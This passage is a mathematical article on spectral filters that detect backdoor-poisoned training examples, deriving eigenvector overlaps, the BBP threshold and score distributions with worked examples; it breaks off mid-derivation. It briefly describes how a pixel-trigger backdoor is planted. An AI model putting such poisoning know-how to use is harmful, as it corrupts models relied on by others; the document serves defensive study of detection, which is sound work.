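# Eigenvector overlap and the accuracy of spectral filters for poisoned data

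## The filter, the statistical model and the measures of accuracy

Spectral filtering removes planted examples from the training data of a machine-learning model. The filter finds the direction in which the data vary most, scores every example by how far along that direction it lies, and deletes the examples with the highest scores. It does not need a description of the planted examples. Its accuracy depends on whether the direction of greatest variation is also the direction that separates planted examples from clean ones. In high-dimensional data the two directions can differ greatly. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices, can be used to predict how much they differ.

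Data poisoning means adding corrupted examples to a model's training data. In its older form, the attacker aims to make the trained model less accurate overall. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but misclassify any input that carries a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker can take some photographs of aeroplanes, turn one pixel grey in each, label them "bird" and add them to the training set. A network trained on this data still recognises ordinary aeroplanes, but it classifies an aeroplane with the grey pixel as a bird. Accuracy on a clean test set does not reveal the backdoor, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger has to look elsewhere, most obviously in the training data.

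### The spectral-signature algorithm

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the form of the filter that most later work uses. In the paper's setting, the attacker can tamper with the training data and knows the network's architecture and training procedure, but the defender trains the network. The defender proceeds as follows.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
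2. Take all n examples that carry one particular label, and record each one's representation, meaning the list of p numbers that a late layer of the network produces for it.
3. Subtract the class average from every representation and stack the results into a matrix M with n rows and p columns.
4. Compute the top right singular vector of M. This is the unit vector v along which the centred representations have the largest sum of squared projections.
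5. Score each example by the square of its projection on v.
6. Delete the examples with the top 1.5·ε scores, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from a fresh random initialisation on what remains.

The first round of training is used only to produce the representations. Tran and colleagues also tried the filter directly on the images and found the signal too weak. Their explanation is that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training amplifies it in the later layers, and poisoned images that look ordinary end up with representations far from the rest of their class.

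Squaring the projection is only a convenience. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which calls the method the "PCA defense", describes the score as an absolute value instead, which ranks the examples identically and so deletes the same ones. Dropping the sign is necessary, because v and −v are equally good answers to step 4 and a defender cannot tell in advance which end of the axis holds the poison. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, still uses the squared score of 2018, explaining that it remains a widely used reference defence even though stronger variants exist.

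### A two-group Gaussian model

A simple model shows why the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with poison. Let each point in the class be

x = μ + bΔ + z.

Here μ is the mean of the clean points. The label b is 1 for poisoned points, which make up a share ε of the data, and 0 for clean points. The separation vector Δ runs from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. The noise z is standard Gaussian in p dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. It is independent of b, so poisoned and clean points scatter in the same way around their respective means.

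The average of x is μ + εΔ. Subtract it, and use the fact that b has variance ε(1−ε):

x − E[x] = (b − ε)Δ + z

Cov(x) = I + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

A covariance matrix records the variance of the data along every direction at once: for a unit vector v, the number vᵀCov(x)v is the variance along v. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a covariance matrix the eigenvalue equals the variance along the eigenvector, so the top eigenvector points where the data vary most. In the two-group model every direction perpendicular to Δ has variance 1, while the direction of Δ has variance 1 + ℓ, with

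ℓ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

The spike strength ℓ is the extra variance that poison creates by giving the class two centres. Tran and colleagues derive the same term in their appendix for two groups with arbitrary covariances. The model above is the special case in which both covariances are the identity.

For example, in a class of 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images whose means lie 5 noise standard deviations apart, ε = 250/5,250 = 0.0476 and ℓ is about 1.13, so the variance along Δ is a little more than twice that in any perpendicular direction. The score identifies the minority because, after centring, the poisoned mean lies 4.76 noise standard deviations from the origin along Δ, while the clean mean lies only 0.24 away on the other side.

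In theory, the filter always finds the direction of Δ, because the top eigenvector of Cov(x) lies exactly along Δ whenever ℓ > 0, however weak the poison.

### Samples, dimensions and the BBP threshold

Cov(x) describes an infinite population, but the defender has only n points and must estimate it with the sample covariance MᵀM/n, whose top eigenvector is the vector v of step 4. If p stays fixed while n grows, the sample covariance converges to the population covariance and v converges to Δ. Image classifiers are far from that limit. In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, each representation has 4,096 numbers and each class has about 5,000 clean examples, so a defender has only slightly more points than dimensions.

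The natural limit for such data is one in which p and n grow together while p/n approaches a constant γ, the aspect ratio. The sampling errors then never average out. For pure noise, where every population eigenvalue equals 1, the sample eigenvalues spread over the whole interval from (1−√γ)² to (1+√γ)², a result known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 4,096 features and 5,250 points, γ is 0.78 and the upper end of the interval is about 3.5. So even a class with no structure would have some direction along which the sample variance is about 3.5 times the true variance. Poison that doubles the variance along Δ adds less variance than sampling error alone adds along such a direction.

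It succeeds only above a critical strength:

ℓ = √γ.

This is the BBP threshold. Above it, the top sample eigenvalue separates from the noise interval and converges to (1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ), and the squared cosine between v and Δ approaches a positive limit. At or below it, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the interval, where it would be without any poison, and the squared cosine tends to zero. Baron (2026) derives both results in the lecture notes *Random matrix theory* and points out that the squared cosine rises continuously from zero, so a spike just past the threshold helps the defender very little.

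The name comes from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, they proved the transition for complex Gaussian data with at least as many points as features, and conjectured the same critical value for real data. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) found the limit of the largest eigenvalue for both real and complex data, without assuming Gaussian entries and for any aspect ratio. They also compared the limit with simulations. With 1,000 features, 2,000 points and a population eigenvalue of 4, the predicted top sample eigenvalue is 4.67; they observed 4.59 with Gaussian entries and 4.67 with entries of plus or minus one.

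*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives a result that applies to two groups with different means, a case neither of those papers treats. It studies a noise matrix plus a signal matrix of rank one. The centred data have this form, with the column of labels multiplied by the row vector Δ as the signal. The theorem covers both the right singular vector and the left one, which lists the scores of the n points up to scale. At or below the threshold, the left singular vector loses all correlation with the true labels, just as v loses all correlation with Δ.

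In the running example √γ is 0.883, and ℓ reaches that value when the two means lie 4.41 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a defender who knew Δ could cut halfway between the two centres and misplace only about 1.4% of each group, but one who relied on the top eigenvector would, in the limit, do no better than with a random direction. Poison is easier to find when there is more of it. With 500 poisoned images instead of 250, the critical distance falls to 3.23 because ε(1−ε) nearly doubles.

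The threshold limits the top eigenvector, but not necessarily other methods. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) applies the same transition to Gaussian clusters that differ only in their means. The paper finds that with many clusters, the data contain enough information to group the points even below the spectral threshold, but it conjectures that no fast algorithm can do so.

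Tran and colleagues also give a finite-sample guarantee, which is far more conservative. It requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 10/ε, a distance of at least 14.5 in this example, and a number of points of order p·log(n)/ε. If the unstated constant in that expression were 1, the example would need more than a million images in the class. The guarantee holds under much weaker assumptions about the noise, but it cannot describe what happens with 5,250 images, where the exact asymptotic theory can at least be tried.

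### Precision, recall and the meaning of ε

Recall and precision measure a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of the poisoned points that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed points that are poisoned. Suppose 250 of the 5,250 images are poisoned, and the filter deletes 375 images, one and a half times that number. If 225 of the deleted images are poisoned, recall is 225/250, or 90%, and precision is 225/375, or 60%. The other 150 deleted images are 3% of the clean data. Deleting 375 images at random would give an average precision of 4.8%, the poisoned share of the whole dataset, and an average recall of 7.1%.

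Once the defender fixes how many points to delete, each of the two measures determines the other. The removal budget k is the number of deletions divided by the number of poisoned points, so recall equals k times precision. With k = 1.5, as in the example, precision cannot exceed two thirds even if the filter deletes every poisoned point.

Precision also depends on which images are counted. Step 7 runs the filter on every class, so a training set with ten classes and one target would lose 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Overall precision could not exceed 6.7%, however good the scores. Precision within the poisoned class is more informative, because only that class contains both clean and poisoned images for the filter to separate.

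The formal definition of success in Tran and colleagues' analysis constrains precision fairly loosely. They call two groups spectrally separable if some cut-off leaves fewer than a share ε of the clean points above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points below it. Deleting everything above such a cut-off gives a recall above 1−ε, but precision is only guaranteed to be above one half, because clean points are much more numerous.

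*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an experiment in which the filter performed poorly. The filter flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most of the class pairs tested, none of the 135 was poisoned, so precision and recall were both zero. In the best case, the filter found almost half the poisoned images, which gives a recall just under 50% and a precision of at most 37%. The paper mentions 800 images, but 135 is 15% of 900, so the 800 are presumably only the clean images.

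That small ambiguity is a common one. Tran and colleagues themselves use ε for a number of images in the algorithm, for a share of the whole mixture in the theory, and for a percentage of added images in the results, where 250 images on top of 5,000 count as 5%. Hayase and colleagues state the last convention outright: they divide the poisoned examples by the uncorrupted examples of the target class. In the two-group model ε has to be a share of all the points under the filter. If r is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, the conversion is

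ε = r/(1+r),

which turns 5% into 4.76% and 10% into 9.09%. Forgetting to convert overstates ℓ by about 5% in the first case and 9% in the second. That is tolerable far above the BBP threshold, but near it the error can put a data set on the wrong side.

Tamang gives poisoning rates as a share of the entire training set, a third habit that causes more trouble than the first two. His attack relabels images from the other classes as the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, a rate of 1% means 500 poisoned images in a target class of 5,500, so ε, the poisoned share of that class, is 9.09%. At a rate of 10%, the target class holds 5,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, so ε is one half. The centres of the two groups are then equally far from the class average, and there is no minority for the squared score to detect.

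## How closely the top sample eigenvector points toward the poison

In the two-group model, only the spike strength ℓ and the aspect ratio γ determine how far the top sample eigenvector v turns away from the separation vector Δ. The overlap β² is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. As n and p grow together with p/n approaching γ,

β² → (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ,

β² → 0 if ℓ ≤ √γ.

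The overlap ranges from 0, when v and Δ are perpendicular, to 1, when v lies exactly along Δ. In the running example with the two means 5 noise standard deviations apart, where ℓ is 1.13 and γ is 0.78, the formula gives β² = 0.23, an angle of about 61 degrees. This is much better than chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096. Still, more than three quarters of the squared length of v lies in directions unrelated to the poison.

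### Deriving the formula

The derivation requires some linear algebra and one fact about the eigenvalues of pure noise. It follows Shi's *Asymptotic Joint Distribution of Extreme Sample Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (2013), which treats any fixed number of spikes. The steps are shorter with a single spike.

Rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along Δ. Standard Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation, so this costs nothing. Each centred point i now consists of one number tᵢ, its coordinate along Δ, and a list yᵢ of the other p−1 coordinates. The number tᵢ carries the poison signal plus one coordinate of noise, and its variance is 1+ℓ. The list yᵢ is pure noise and independent of tᵢ. The sample covariance then has three distinct blocks:

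a = (1/n) Σ tᵢ², the sample variance along Δ;

c = (1/n) Σ tᵢyᵢ, the sample covariances between the Δ coordinate and the others;

B = (1/n) Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ, the sample covariance of the noise coordinates.

With unlimited data, c would be zero and the top eigenvector would lie along Δ. With n points, each entry of c is a small random number, typically about 0.02 in the example. But c has 4,095 entries, and their squares add up to about γ(1+ℓ) = 1.66, which is more than ℓ. These chance correlations pull v away from Δ.

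Now write the eigenvector as (1, w), with its component along Δ set to 1 and its length left for later. The eigenvalue equation splits into two:

a + cᵀw = λ

c + Bw = λw

The second gives w = (λI − B)⁻¹c. Substituting this into the first leaves one equation for the eigenvalue:

λ = a + cᵀ(λI − B)⁻¹c.

The sample variance a converges to 1+ℓ. For the other term, hold the noise coordinates fixed. Because the tᵢ are independent of them, c has mean zero and covariance (1+ℓ)B/n. So if xⱼ is an eigenvalue of B, the squared component of c along the corresponding eigenvector is (1+ℓ)xⱼ/n on average, and

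cᵀ(λI − B)⁻¹c ≈ (1+ℓ) · (1/n) Σ xⱼ/(λ − xⱼ) → (1+ℓ)γm.

Here m stands for the average of x/(λ − x) over all the noise eigenvalues. It depends on λ. The factor γ appears because the sum has about p terms and the formula divides by n. The eigenvalue equation becomes

λ = (1+ℓ)(1 + γm).

The Marchenko–Pastur law determines m. In a form that Baron uses to locate the top eigenvalue, the law implies

λm = (1 + m)(1 + γm)

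for every λ above the noise interval. Dividing this by m gives λ = (1 + 1/m)(1 + γm). Comparison with the eigenvalue equation shows at once that m = 1/ℓ, and therefore

λ = (1+ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

The limit of the top sample eigenvalue is larger than the true variance along Δ, 1+ℓ, by a factor of 1 + γ/ℓ. In the example, the true variance is 2.13 and the top sample eigenvalue is 3.60.

The same equations give the BBP threshold. As λ falls from infinity to the upper end of the noise interval, (1+√γ)², the average m rises from 0 to 1/√γ. The solution m = 1/ℓ therefore exists only if ℓ is greater than √γ. For a weaker spike, no eigenvalue separates from the noise.

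It remains to find the length of the vector (1, w). From the expression for w,

‖w‖² = cᵀ(λI − B)⁻²c → (1+ℓ)γ × the average of x/(λ − x)².

That average is the derivative of m with respect to λ, with the sign reversed. Writing the Marchenko–Pastur relation as λ = 1/m + 1 + γ + γm and differentiating gives dλ/dm = γ − 1/m², which equals γ − ℓ² at m = 1/ℓ. The average is therefore 1/(ℓ² − γ), and

‖w‖² → γ(1+ℓ)/(ℓ² − γ).

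The squared cosine between (1, w) and the first axis is 1/(1 + ‖w‖²), so

β² → (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ² + γℓ) = (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ).

In the example ‖w‖² is 3.29. For each unit of squared length along Δ, the eigenvector has 3.29 units spread over the noise coordinates.

As ℓ decreases to √γ, the denominator ℓ² − γ goes to zero, so ‖w‖² grows without limit and β² falls to zero. Below this threshold, β² stays at zero. The top eigenvalue is then at the upper end of the noise interval, so close to the noise eigenvalues that the average of x/(λ − x)² diverges.

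Baron derives the same formula differently. The matrix (zI − S)⁻¹, where S is the whole sample covariance, becomes infinite as z approaches an eigenvalue of S. Near the top eigenvalue λ, its component along Δ behaves like β²/(z − λ), so the coefficient of this term is the overlap. Baron also checks the eigenvalue formula on a single simulated matrix with 2,000 features, ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.3. The predicted top eigenvalue is 2.60, just outside the noise interval, which ends at 2.40.

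### Reading the formula

If γ tends to 0, so that there are many more points than features, β² tends to 1 for any fixed ℓ. The overlap also tends to 1 as ℓ tends to infinity, but slowly. The shortfall is

1 − β² = γ(1+ℓ)/(ℓ(ℓ+γ)),

which is close to γ/ℓ for strong spikes. Halving the remaining error takes about twice the spike strength.

With as many features as points, the formula reduces to β² = 1 − 1/ℓ. At ℓ = 2, where poison triples the variance along Δ, the overlap is 0.50. The same spike gives an overlap of 0.93 with ten points per feature, and 0 with four features per point.

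Just above the threshold the overlap grows in a straight line:

β² ≈ 2(ℓ/√γ − 1)/(1 + √γ).

In the running example, the exact formula and the straight-line approximation both predict an overlap of 0.04 for a spike 4% above the threshold. At 28% above, where the two means are 5 standard deviations apart, the approximation gives 0.30 and the exact formula gives 0.23, so the approximation is useful only very near the threshold.

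For the running example, the limits are as follows.

| Distance between the means | ℓ | Top sample eigenvalue | β² | Angle between v and Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.41 or less | 0.88 or less | 3.55 | 0 | 90° |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 3.55 | 0.04 | 78° |
| 5 | 1.13 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 61° |
| 6 | 1.63 | 3.89 | 0.48 | 46° |
| 8 | 2.90 | 4.95 | 0.72 | 32° |
| 10 | 4.54 | 6.49 | 0.82 | 25° |

As the distance grows from 4.41 to 6 standard deviations, the eigenvector goes from uninformative to roughly half aligned with Δ. The overlap then grows slowly, reaching 0.9 only at a distance of 13.3. At a distance of 5, the top eigenvalue is only 0.05 above the upper end of the noise interval, even though v already has a substantial component along Δ. A defender who looks only at the eigenvalues could easily miss a spike this small, especially since the top eigenvalue of a finite sample fluctuates.

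Data set size matters too. Baron rearranges the threshold condition into a critical number of samples, p/ℓ² in the present notation. If the two means are 4 standard deviations apart and the poisoned fraction stays at 4.76%, ℓ is 0.73 and the critical number is about 7,800 images. In the limit, the top eigenvector carries no information about this poison with 5,250 images but would carry some with 10,000, although no individual image would be any easier to classify.

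The poisoned fraction and the distance between the means enter the formula only through ℓ. If an attacker doubles the number of poisoned images from 250 to 500 and moves the means to 3.7 standard deviations apart, ℓ stays at 1.13. The overlap rises slightly, to 0.25, because the extra images lower γ. For a fixed distance, ℓ is largest when half of the class is poisoned. In Tamang's experiment with a 10% poisoning rate, ε is one half, so the top eigenvector should point toward Δ more closely than at any lower ε with the same distance and aspect ratio. The squared score still fails there, because a high overlap helps a filter only if one can also tell from the scores which end of the axis to delete.

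### The second overlap, between scores and labels

The overlap β² describes a direction in feature space. But the filter deletes points, and it ranks them by their scores. For that purpose the more relevant quantity is the label overlap α², the squared correlation between the scores of the n points and their true poisoned or clean labels. Its limit above the threshold is

α² → (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + 1/ℓ),

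and at or below the threshold it is 0. The numerator is the same as for β². In the denominator, 1/ℓ replaces γ/ℓ.

Both overlaps come from one singular value decomposition of the data matrix M. Its top term is σuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value, v is a unit vector with one entry per feature and u is a unit vector with one entry per point. Since Mv = σu, u is the list of scores divided by σ. Comparing v with Δ shows how well the defender has found the direction of the poison, and comparing u with the list of labels shows how well the scores distinguish poisoned from clean points.

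The formula for α² has two factors, each corresponding to a different source of error. Let t be the list of scores that the points would receive from a defender who knew Δ. The relation Mᵀu = σv, read along Δ, gives tᵀu = σβ. The squared length of t is about n(1+ℓ) and σ² is nλ, so the squared correlation between u and t is

λβ²/(1+ℓ) = (1 + γ/ℓ)β² = 1 − γ/ℓ².

Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and Prediction of Principal Component Scores in High-Dimensional Settings*, prove this limit for the correlation between the scores from a sample eigenvector and those from the true one. It measures the cost of not knowing Δ. Even the scores in t are imperfect, however, because each contains one coordinate of noise along Δ. Of their total variance 1+ℓ, only ℓ comes from the labels, so the squared correlation between t and the labels is ℓ/(1+ℓ). With Gaussian noise, the part of u that is perpendicular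 to t points in a random direction, and in the limit it has no correlation with the labels. The two factors therefore multiply:

α² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) · ℓ/(1+ℓ).

In the running example with the means 5 standard deviations apart, the factors are 0.39 and 0.53, and their product is 0.21. Most of the loss comes from the error in the eigenvector's direction. When the means are 10 standard deviations apart, the factors are 0.96 and 0.82, so most of the loss comes from noise along Δ, which a better estimate of the direction would not remove.

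The ratio of the two overlaps, α²/β², is (ℓ+γ)/(ℓ+1), so they are equal when there are as many features as points. With fewer features than points, as in the running example, α² is smaller. With γ = 0.1 and ℓ = 2, v has an overlap of 0.93 with Δ, but the scores have a squared correlation of only 0.65 with the labels. When features outnumber points, α² is larger. With γ = 10 and ℓ = 10, β² is 0.45 and α² is 0.82, so a filter could rank the points well using a direction that is a poor estimate of Δ.

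This last case is possible because the defender scores the same points that produced v. The eigenvector partly fits their noise, which inflates their scores. In the running example at a distance of 5, the variance of the scores is 3.60, the top sample eigenvalue. Fresh data from the same distribution would have a variance of only 1 + ℓβ² = 1.26 along the same v. Lee and colleagues show that the ratio of a fresh score's typical size to an original score's tends to ℓ/(ℓ+γ), which is 0.59 here.

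Lee and colleagues first demonstrate the effect with 100 simulated points, each measured on 5,000 features, from three groups that differ only in their means. The scores of a second sample from the same groups lie much closer to zero than those of the first. The estimated shrinkage factors for the first two components are 0.465 and 0.329, and dividing the second sample's scores by these factors makes the two samples comparable.

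In the limit, the inflation does not harm a filter. Fresh scores have a squared correlation of ℓβ²/(1 + ℓβ²) with their labels, and substituting the formula for β² gives exactly α². Reusing the data multiplies the gap between the two groups and the scatter within each by the same factor, so their ratio, the standardised gap, does not change. Computing v on one half of the data and scoring the other half would therefore not improve the defender's ranking, and it would lose accuracy because v would come from fewer points.

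### Who proved what, and for which noise

Several authors derived the formulas under different assumptions about the data. These assumptions matter for poisoned data because the coordinate along Δ is a mixture of two groups, so it is not Gaussian even when the noise is.

Baik and Silverstein credit Johnstone with the spiked model, in which all but a few eigenvalues of the covariance matrix equal 1. The model was motivated partly by real data in which a few sample eigenvalues were well separated from the rest. Baik and colleagues cite a speech data set with 162 recordings of one phoneme, each measured at 256 points. Péché had already shown, for complex Gaussian data with as many features as data points, that the top sample eigenvalue does not separate if the largest population eigenvalues are equal and below 2 (ℓ below 1 in the present notation). Baik and colleagues proved a general threshold,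 which equals 2 in this case.

Their theorem covers only eigenvalues, so it doesn't give the overlap. They also remark that the critical value came from the details of their calculation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. The block derivation provides one, which is that the noise eigenvalues can raise m only as far as 1/√γ.

Paul (2007) derived the limiting angle between the sample and population eigenvectors in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*. According to Lee and colleagues, Paul's proof assumes Gaussian data and γ between 0 and 1, and Nadler (2008) obtained the same limit for Gaussian noise and any positive γ in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*. Nadler's method treats the sample covariance as a small perturbation of a simpler matrix and also gives approximations for fixed n and p, which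 the limit theorems do not.

Lee and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with a weaker one. After rotation and rescaling, all the entries of the data matrix must be independent draws from one distribution with a finite fourth moment. Their conclusion is also slightly weaker. They show that the overlap converges in probability, meaning that the chance of a deviation of any fixed size or more from the limit goes to zero, whereas Paul shows that it converges with probability one. Genetic data motivated the extension, since a genotype takes only the values 0, 1 and 2 and so isn't Gaussian.

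Strictly, this assumption still excludes poisoned data, because in the two-group model the rescaled coordinate along Δ has a different distribution from the others. The three-group simulation breaks the assumption in the same way, yet the correction worked there, which suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary. Shi confirms this for data with more points than features (n > p). In Shi's theorem, the spike coordinate may have any distribution with a finite fourth moment, as long as it is independent of the noise coordinates. The noise coordinates must be independent and identically distributed with variance 1, but need not be Gaussian. The two-group model satisfies these conditions, so the theorem justifies the formula for β² in the running example. The restriction to n > p excludes small classes and very wide layers.

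Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also cover those cases and give both overlaps. With Gaussian noise, their signal matrix can be any fixed matrix, so a column of zeros and ones is allowed. They state the result for matrices with at least as many columns as rows, so in the running example the rows would be features and the columns would be points. The left singular vector then has overlap β² and the right has overlap α². If features outnumber points, transposing the matrix swaps the two roles and gives the same pair of formulas.

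Their general theorem also allows noise that is not Gaussian. The singular values of the noise must settle into a limiting distribution on a bounded interval, and the largest must converge to the upper end of that interval. The threshold and the overlaps depend on the shape of this distribution, so noise with unequal variances in different directions changes both. The theorem also requires the signal's two vectors to have random entries whose distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. This rules out distributions with gaps, such as labels that are either 0 or 1. Gaussian noise does not need this condition because it has no preferred directions, so every signal of a given strength is equivalent to one that points in a random direction.

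## From overlap to the distribution of scores

A filter can separate poisoned points from clean ones only if the two groups' scores lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each group. The standardised gap d measures this as the distance between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. At d = 0 the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the filter does no better than chance. At d = 4, a cut halfway between the two means leaves 2.3% of each group on the wrong side.

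### A point that played no part in computing the eigenvector

Suppose the defender has already computed v from n points and now receives one more from the same distribution. After subtraction of the class average, the new point is (b − ε)Δ + z, and its score is

s = vᵀ[(b − ε)Δ + z] = (b − ε)β‖Δ‖ + vᵀz.

The factor β appears because it is the cosine of the angle between v and Δ, with the sign of v chosen to make it positive. The noise z is independent of v, and v has length 1, so vᵀz is a standard Gaussian number whichever way v points. Fresh poisoned scores therefore have mean (1−ε)β‖Δ‖, fresh clean scores have mean −εβ‖Δ‖, and both have variance 1. The standardised gap is

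d = β‖Δ‖.

An error in the estimated class average moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect d.

In the running example with the means 5 standard deviations apart, β is 0.48 and d is 2.41, so a halfway cut misplaces 11% of each group. A defender who knew Δ would have d = 5, and a halfway cut would then misplace 0.6% of each group.

Substituting the limit of β², and writing ‖Δ‖² as ℓ/(ε(1−ε)), gives d in terms of the three quantities that describe the problem:

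d² = (ℓ² − γ) / ((ℓ + γ) ε(1−ε)) if ℓ > √γ,

and d = 0 at or below the BBP threshold.

### The points that produced the eigenvector

A spectral filter scores the same points that were used to compute v, and v partly fits their noise. The noise zᵢ of point i is therefore not independent of v, so the calculation for a fresh point, which takes vᵀz to be standard Gaussian, does not apply.

A symmetry argument avoids the difficulty. Up to a constant factor, the list of scores is the top left singular vector u of the centred data matrix M. That matrix is the sum of a signal, which is the column of centred labels times the row Δᵀ, and a noise matrix Z with independent standard Gaussian entries. Let y be the column of centred labels, scaled to length 1:

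yᵢ = (bᵢ − ε)/√(nε(1−ε)).

Now take any rotation O of the n-dimensional space of points that leaves y where it is.

1. The rotated matrix OM has the same signal as M, because Oy = y. Its noise is OZ, which has the same distribution as Z.
2. So OM and M have the same distribution, and the same holds for their top left singular vectors, Ou and u.
3. The part of u along y has length α, the square root of the label overlap. The remaining part is perpendicular to y and has length √(1−α²). Its distribution stays the same under every rotation about y, and only a uniformly random direction has this property.

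This gives

u = αy + √(1−α²) r,

where r is a uniformly random unit vector perpendicular to y. Centring adds a small complication, since the scores must sum to zero. The rotation therefore has to leave the vector of ones in place too, and r loses one more dimension out of 5,250.

Any few entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Each entry of u is therefore approximately

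uᵢ ≈ α(bᵢ − ε)/√(nε(1−ε)) + √((1−α²)/n) gᵢ,

with gᵢ standard Gaussian. The random term has the same size for poisoned and clean points, because r has no relation to the labels, so both groups are Gaussian with equal variance. Their means differ by α/√(nε(1−ε)). Dividing this by the standard deviation √((1−α²)/n) cancels n:

d² = α² / ((1−α²) ε(1−ε)).

The argument comes from *Asymptotic Gaussian Fluctuations of Eigenvectors in Spectral Clustering* (Lebeau, Chatelain and Couillet, 2024). Many researchers had already used the Gaussian form of the entries, and a 2019 conference paper had stated it formally without proof. The 2024 paper proves that any fixed number of entries become jointly Gaussian and independent as n and p grow, with variance (1−α²)/n around α times the true signal. Its only assumption about the noise is that rotations leave the noise's distribution unchanged. It also assumes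 that the signal is spread over many points. For two groups, this requires the number of poisoned points to be much larger than √n. In the running example √n is 72, so 250 poisoned images are about 3.5 times that threshold, while a dozen would fall below it.

They also tested the Gaussian form on real images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes with 7,000 in each of ten classes. For every pair of classes, they computed the top eigenvector from the raw pixels of all 14,000 images and assigned each image to a class by the sign of its entry in the eigenvector. For two groups of equal size (ε = 1/2), the Gaussian form predicts that a share Φ(√(α²/(1−α²))) = Φ(d/2) of the images will be assigned to the right class, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The observed accuracies agreed closely with the predictions, both for pairs that are easy to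 tell apart, such as trousers and sandals, and for hard ones, such as bags and ankle boots.

This is good evidence for the shape of the distribution, since raw pixels are far from Gaussian, but it does not test the whole theory. The experimenters used the true labels to measure α² for each pair and did not predict it from ℓ and γ. Also, no pair had a small minority like the one in a poisoned class.

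Equal variance depends on poisoned and clean points scattering in the same way. *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data* (2015) analyzes a clustering method that uses a nonlinear similarity between points, applied to Gaussian groups that may differ in covariance as well as in mean. In that setting, each group's eigenvector entries have their own mean and spread. A poisoned group with unusually tight or loose representations could likewise have its own spread.

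Recall and precision are computed over all the points, while the theorem covers only a fixed number of entries at a time. With Gaussian noise, it is easy to extend the result to these shares. Any two scores are nearly independent given their labels, so the variance of the share of a group above a cut-off tends to zero, and the share converges to its Gaussian value. For a related model, Chen and Kunisky (2025) proved directly, in *Universal entrywise eigenvector fluctuations in delocalized spiked matrix models*, that averages over the entries of the top eigenvector behave as if the fluctuations were Gaussian. Their data form a square symmetric matrix whose noise entries have nearly equal variances and need not be Gaussian.

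### Two derivations, one gap

The formula for fresh points contains β and the formula for the filter's own points contains α, yet they give the same d. The limit of the label overlap can be written as

α² = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ(ℓ+1)).

Subtracting it from 1 leaves

1 − α² = (ℓ + γ)/(ℓ(ℓ+1)),

and the ratio of the two is (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ + γ). Dividing this by ε(1−ε) gives exactly the expression for d² that holds for fresh points.

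The scores themselves are not the same in the two cases. To convert the entries of u back into scores, multiply them by the largest singular value, which is about √(nλ), where λ is the top sample eigenvalue. The standard deviation within each group becomes √(λ(1−α²)), and substituting the limits of λ and α² simplifies it to (ℓ+γ)/ℓ. For fresh points it is 1. The gap between the group means grows by the same factor. In the running example the factor is 1.69:

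| Scores at a distance of 5 | Poisoned mean | Clean mean | Standard deviation within a group | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on Δ itself | 4.76 | −0.24 | 1 | 5 |
| Fresh points projected on v | 2.30 | −0.11 | 1 | 2.41 |
| The points that produced v | 3.88 | −0.19 | 1.69 | 2.41 |

The factor (ℓ+γ)/ℓ is the inverse of the shrinkage factor that Lee and colleagues derived for new observations. Their theorem compares the typical size of the scores of new observations with that of the original scores, but it doesn't separate the part due to group membership from the part due to noise. In the Gaussian calculation, both parts stretch by the same factor.

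Lee and colleagues also measured the effect in real data, using the genotypes of 178 people, 101 of northern and western European ancestry and 77 from Tuscany, at 100,183 positions in the genome. They removed one person at a time, recomputed the top eigenvector from the others and projected the removed person onto it. The scores shrank to 0.319 of their original size on average, and the asymptotic formula gave 0.325. With more than 500 features per point, the original scores were about three times as large as the projected ones.

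Stretching can mislead a defender who reads distances from a plot of the scores. At a true distance of 6 in the running example, the two groups appear 6.13 apart along v, although v has a squared cosine of only 0.48 with Δ. The noise in the scored points widens the gap by more than the misalignment shrinks it. The defender can tell that the separation is worse than it looks only by comparing the gap with the scatter inside each group, which has also grown. Relative to that scatter, the separation d is 4.15.

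### Learning the direction on one half and scoring the other

Machine-learning practitioners often avoid fitting and evaluating a model on the same data. Similarly, one can split the class at random into two halves, compute an eigenvector from each, and score every point with the eigenvector from the other half. No point then influences the eigenvector used to score it, so the scores are not stretched.

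In the two-group model this precaution only loses accuracy, because each eigenvector comes from half as many points. The aspect ratio doubles to 2γ, while ℓ stays the same. The standardised gap becomes

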